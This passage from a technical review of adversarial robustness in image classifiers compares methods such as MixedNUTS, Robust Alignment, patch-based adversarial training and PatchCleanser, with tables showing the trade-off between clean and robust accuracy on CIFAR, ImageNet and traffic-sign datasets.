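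This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong about an unaltered image. MixedNUTS increases this difference by applying a formula with three adjustable numbers to the robust network's scores. The formula increases the top score's lead over the others when that lead is large and reduces it when it is small. Choosing the three numbers and α requires attacking a small set of images once, but no further training.

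On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over a leading robust network and lost only 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Its results under AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the mixture were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The drawback is that every image has to go through two networks. Because the mixture is itself a single classifier, its success also shows that the robust networks it was built from had lost more clean accuracy than their robustness required.

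### Weaker attacks on borderline images

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, looked for training images on which full-strength attacks do little to improve robustness. They selected images that the network labels correctly but can be made to mislabel with a change of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these borderline images hardly affected the network's final robustness, and with a suitable strength it improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust. The researchers suspect that strong attacks on borderline images complicate the boundaries between classes without making the network more robust.

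Their method uses weaker attacks on these images and adds a second term to the loss. The program makes two randomly altered copies of an image, a and b, and attacks them to get a′ and b′. It then trains the network so that

f( λa′ + (1 − λ)b′ ) ≈ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. In other words, the output for a blend of the attacked copies should match the same blend of the outputs for the unattacked ones. This encourages the output to change gradually between the two copies.

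The table shows averages over three training runs of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| Earlier method with a consistency term | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |

Robust Alignment improves on PGD training in both columns but recovers little of the lost clean accuracy. Bunzel lists 93.02% for an ordinary network of this type, so the loss falls from about 10.1 points to 9.3. Its lead over the earlier consistency method is about as large as the variation between runs. On a wider network, its clean accuracy was practically the same as with PGD training (87.54% against 87.49%), and its robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

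### Why patches can cost less

On CIFAR-10, the networks that Rao and colleagues trained with a search for the patch's position had slightly higher clean accuracy than an ordinary network. The unaltered images that made up half of each training batch can't be the main reason, because both Rao's group and Tsipras's group note that norm-bounded training lowers clean accuracy even with such mixed batches.

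A more likely reason is that an 8 × 8 patch leaves 94% of the image untouched. The network can still use fine detail there, as in the toy example, but norm-bounded training makes faint detail unreliable everywhere. Rotations and shifts also preserve most of the detail, and training against them didn't lower clean accuracy either. It rose from 94.6% to 95.0% in experiments by Raghunathan's group.

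Covering part of each training image can also raise clean accuracy by itself, as Cutout does. The network that Rao's group trained on images with patches of random noise is therefore a fairer baseline. Compared with that network, adversarial training with a position search still did not lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but reduced it by up to 0.7 points on GTSRB.

The remaining question is whether patches stay cheap when they can cover the middle of the object, when images are larger, or when the defence has to provide a proof. Results from the studies of patches suggest that it depends on what the patch or mask can hide:

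| Defence | Dataset | Where the patch can be | Ordinary clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, for comparison | CIFAR-10 | no patch, every pixel changes by up to 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Patch training with full position search | CIFAR-10 | outside the centre | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Patch training with full position search | GTSRB | outside the centre | 97.3% | 97.3% |
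| Occlusion training, most robust network | LISA | anywhere | 98.7% | 92.5% |
| Pool of universal patches | Tiny ImageNet | random | 55% | 59% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | anywhere | 84.8% | 83.9% |
| PatchCleanser with mask-pair training | GTSRB | anywhere | 99.2% | 93.7% |

Larger images alone don't seem to cause a loss of clean accuracy. Training with the pool of universal patches raised clean accuracy on 64 × 64 images, and training with the patch generator of Gittings and colleagues did the same for one of their ImageNet networks. However, both methods placed patches at random, so the patches seldom covered the most important part of the object.

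Apart from PGD training, the largest losses in the table are on traffic signs where the patch could cover the symbol. Rao's group saw no loss compared with ordinary training, but only because they kept patches off the centre. A network trained on signs with hidden symbols must classify them by what remains, which may make it less accurate when the symbol is visible. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies used different networks and datasets.

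For certified defences, the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how much of the image the network receives at a time. PatchCleanser gives it most of the image and lost only 0.9 points on ImageNet. In tests by Saha and colleagues, greedy mask training lowered clean accuracy by at most another 1.1 points. Classifying narrow bands of the image separately and taking a vote reached only 44.6% on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the interval bounds of Chiang and colleagues reached 47.8%, a far greater loss than PGD training causes.

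None of these studies met all the conditions for a direct comparison. Such a comparison would train the same network on the same images against both kinds of attack, with the patch free to cover any part of the object. It would also need an ordinary network trained with random occlusion as the baseline, because the accuracy gained from covering part of the image could otherwise hide the accuracy lost to robust training.
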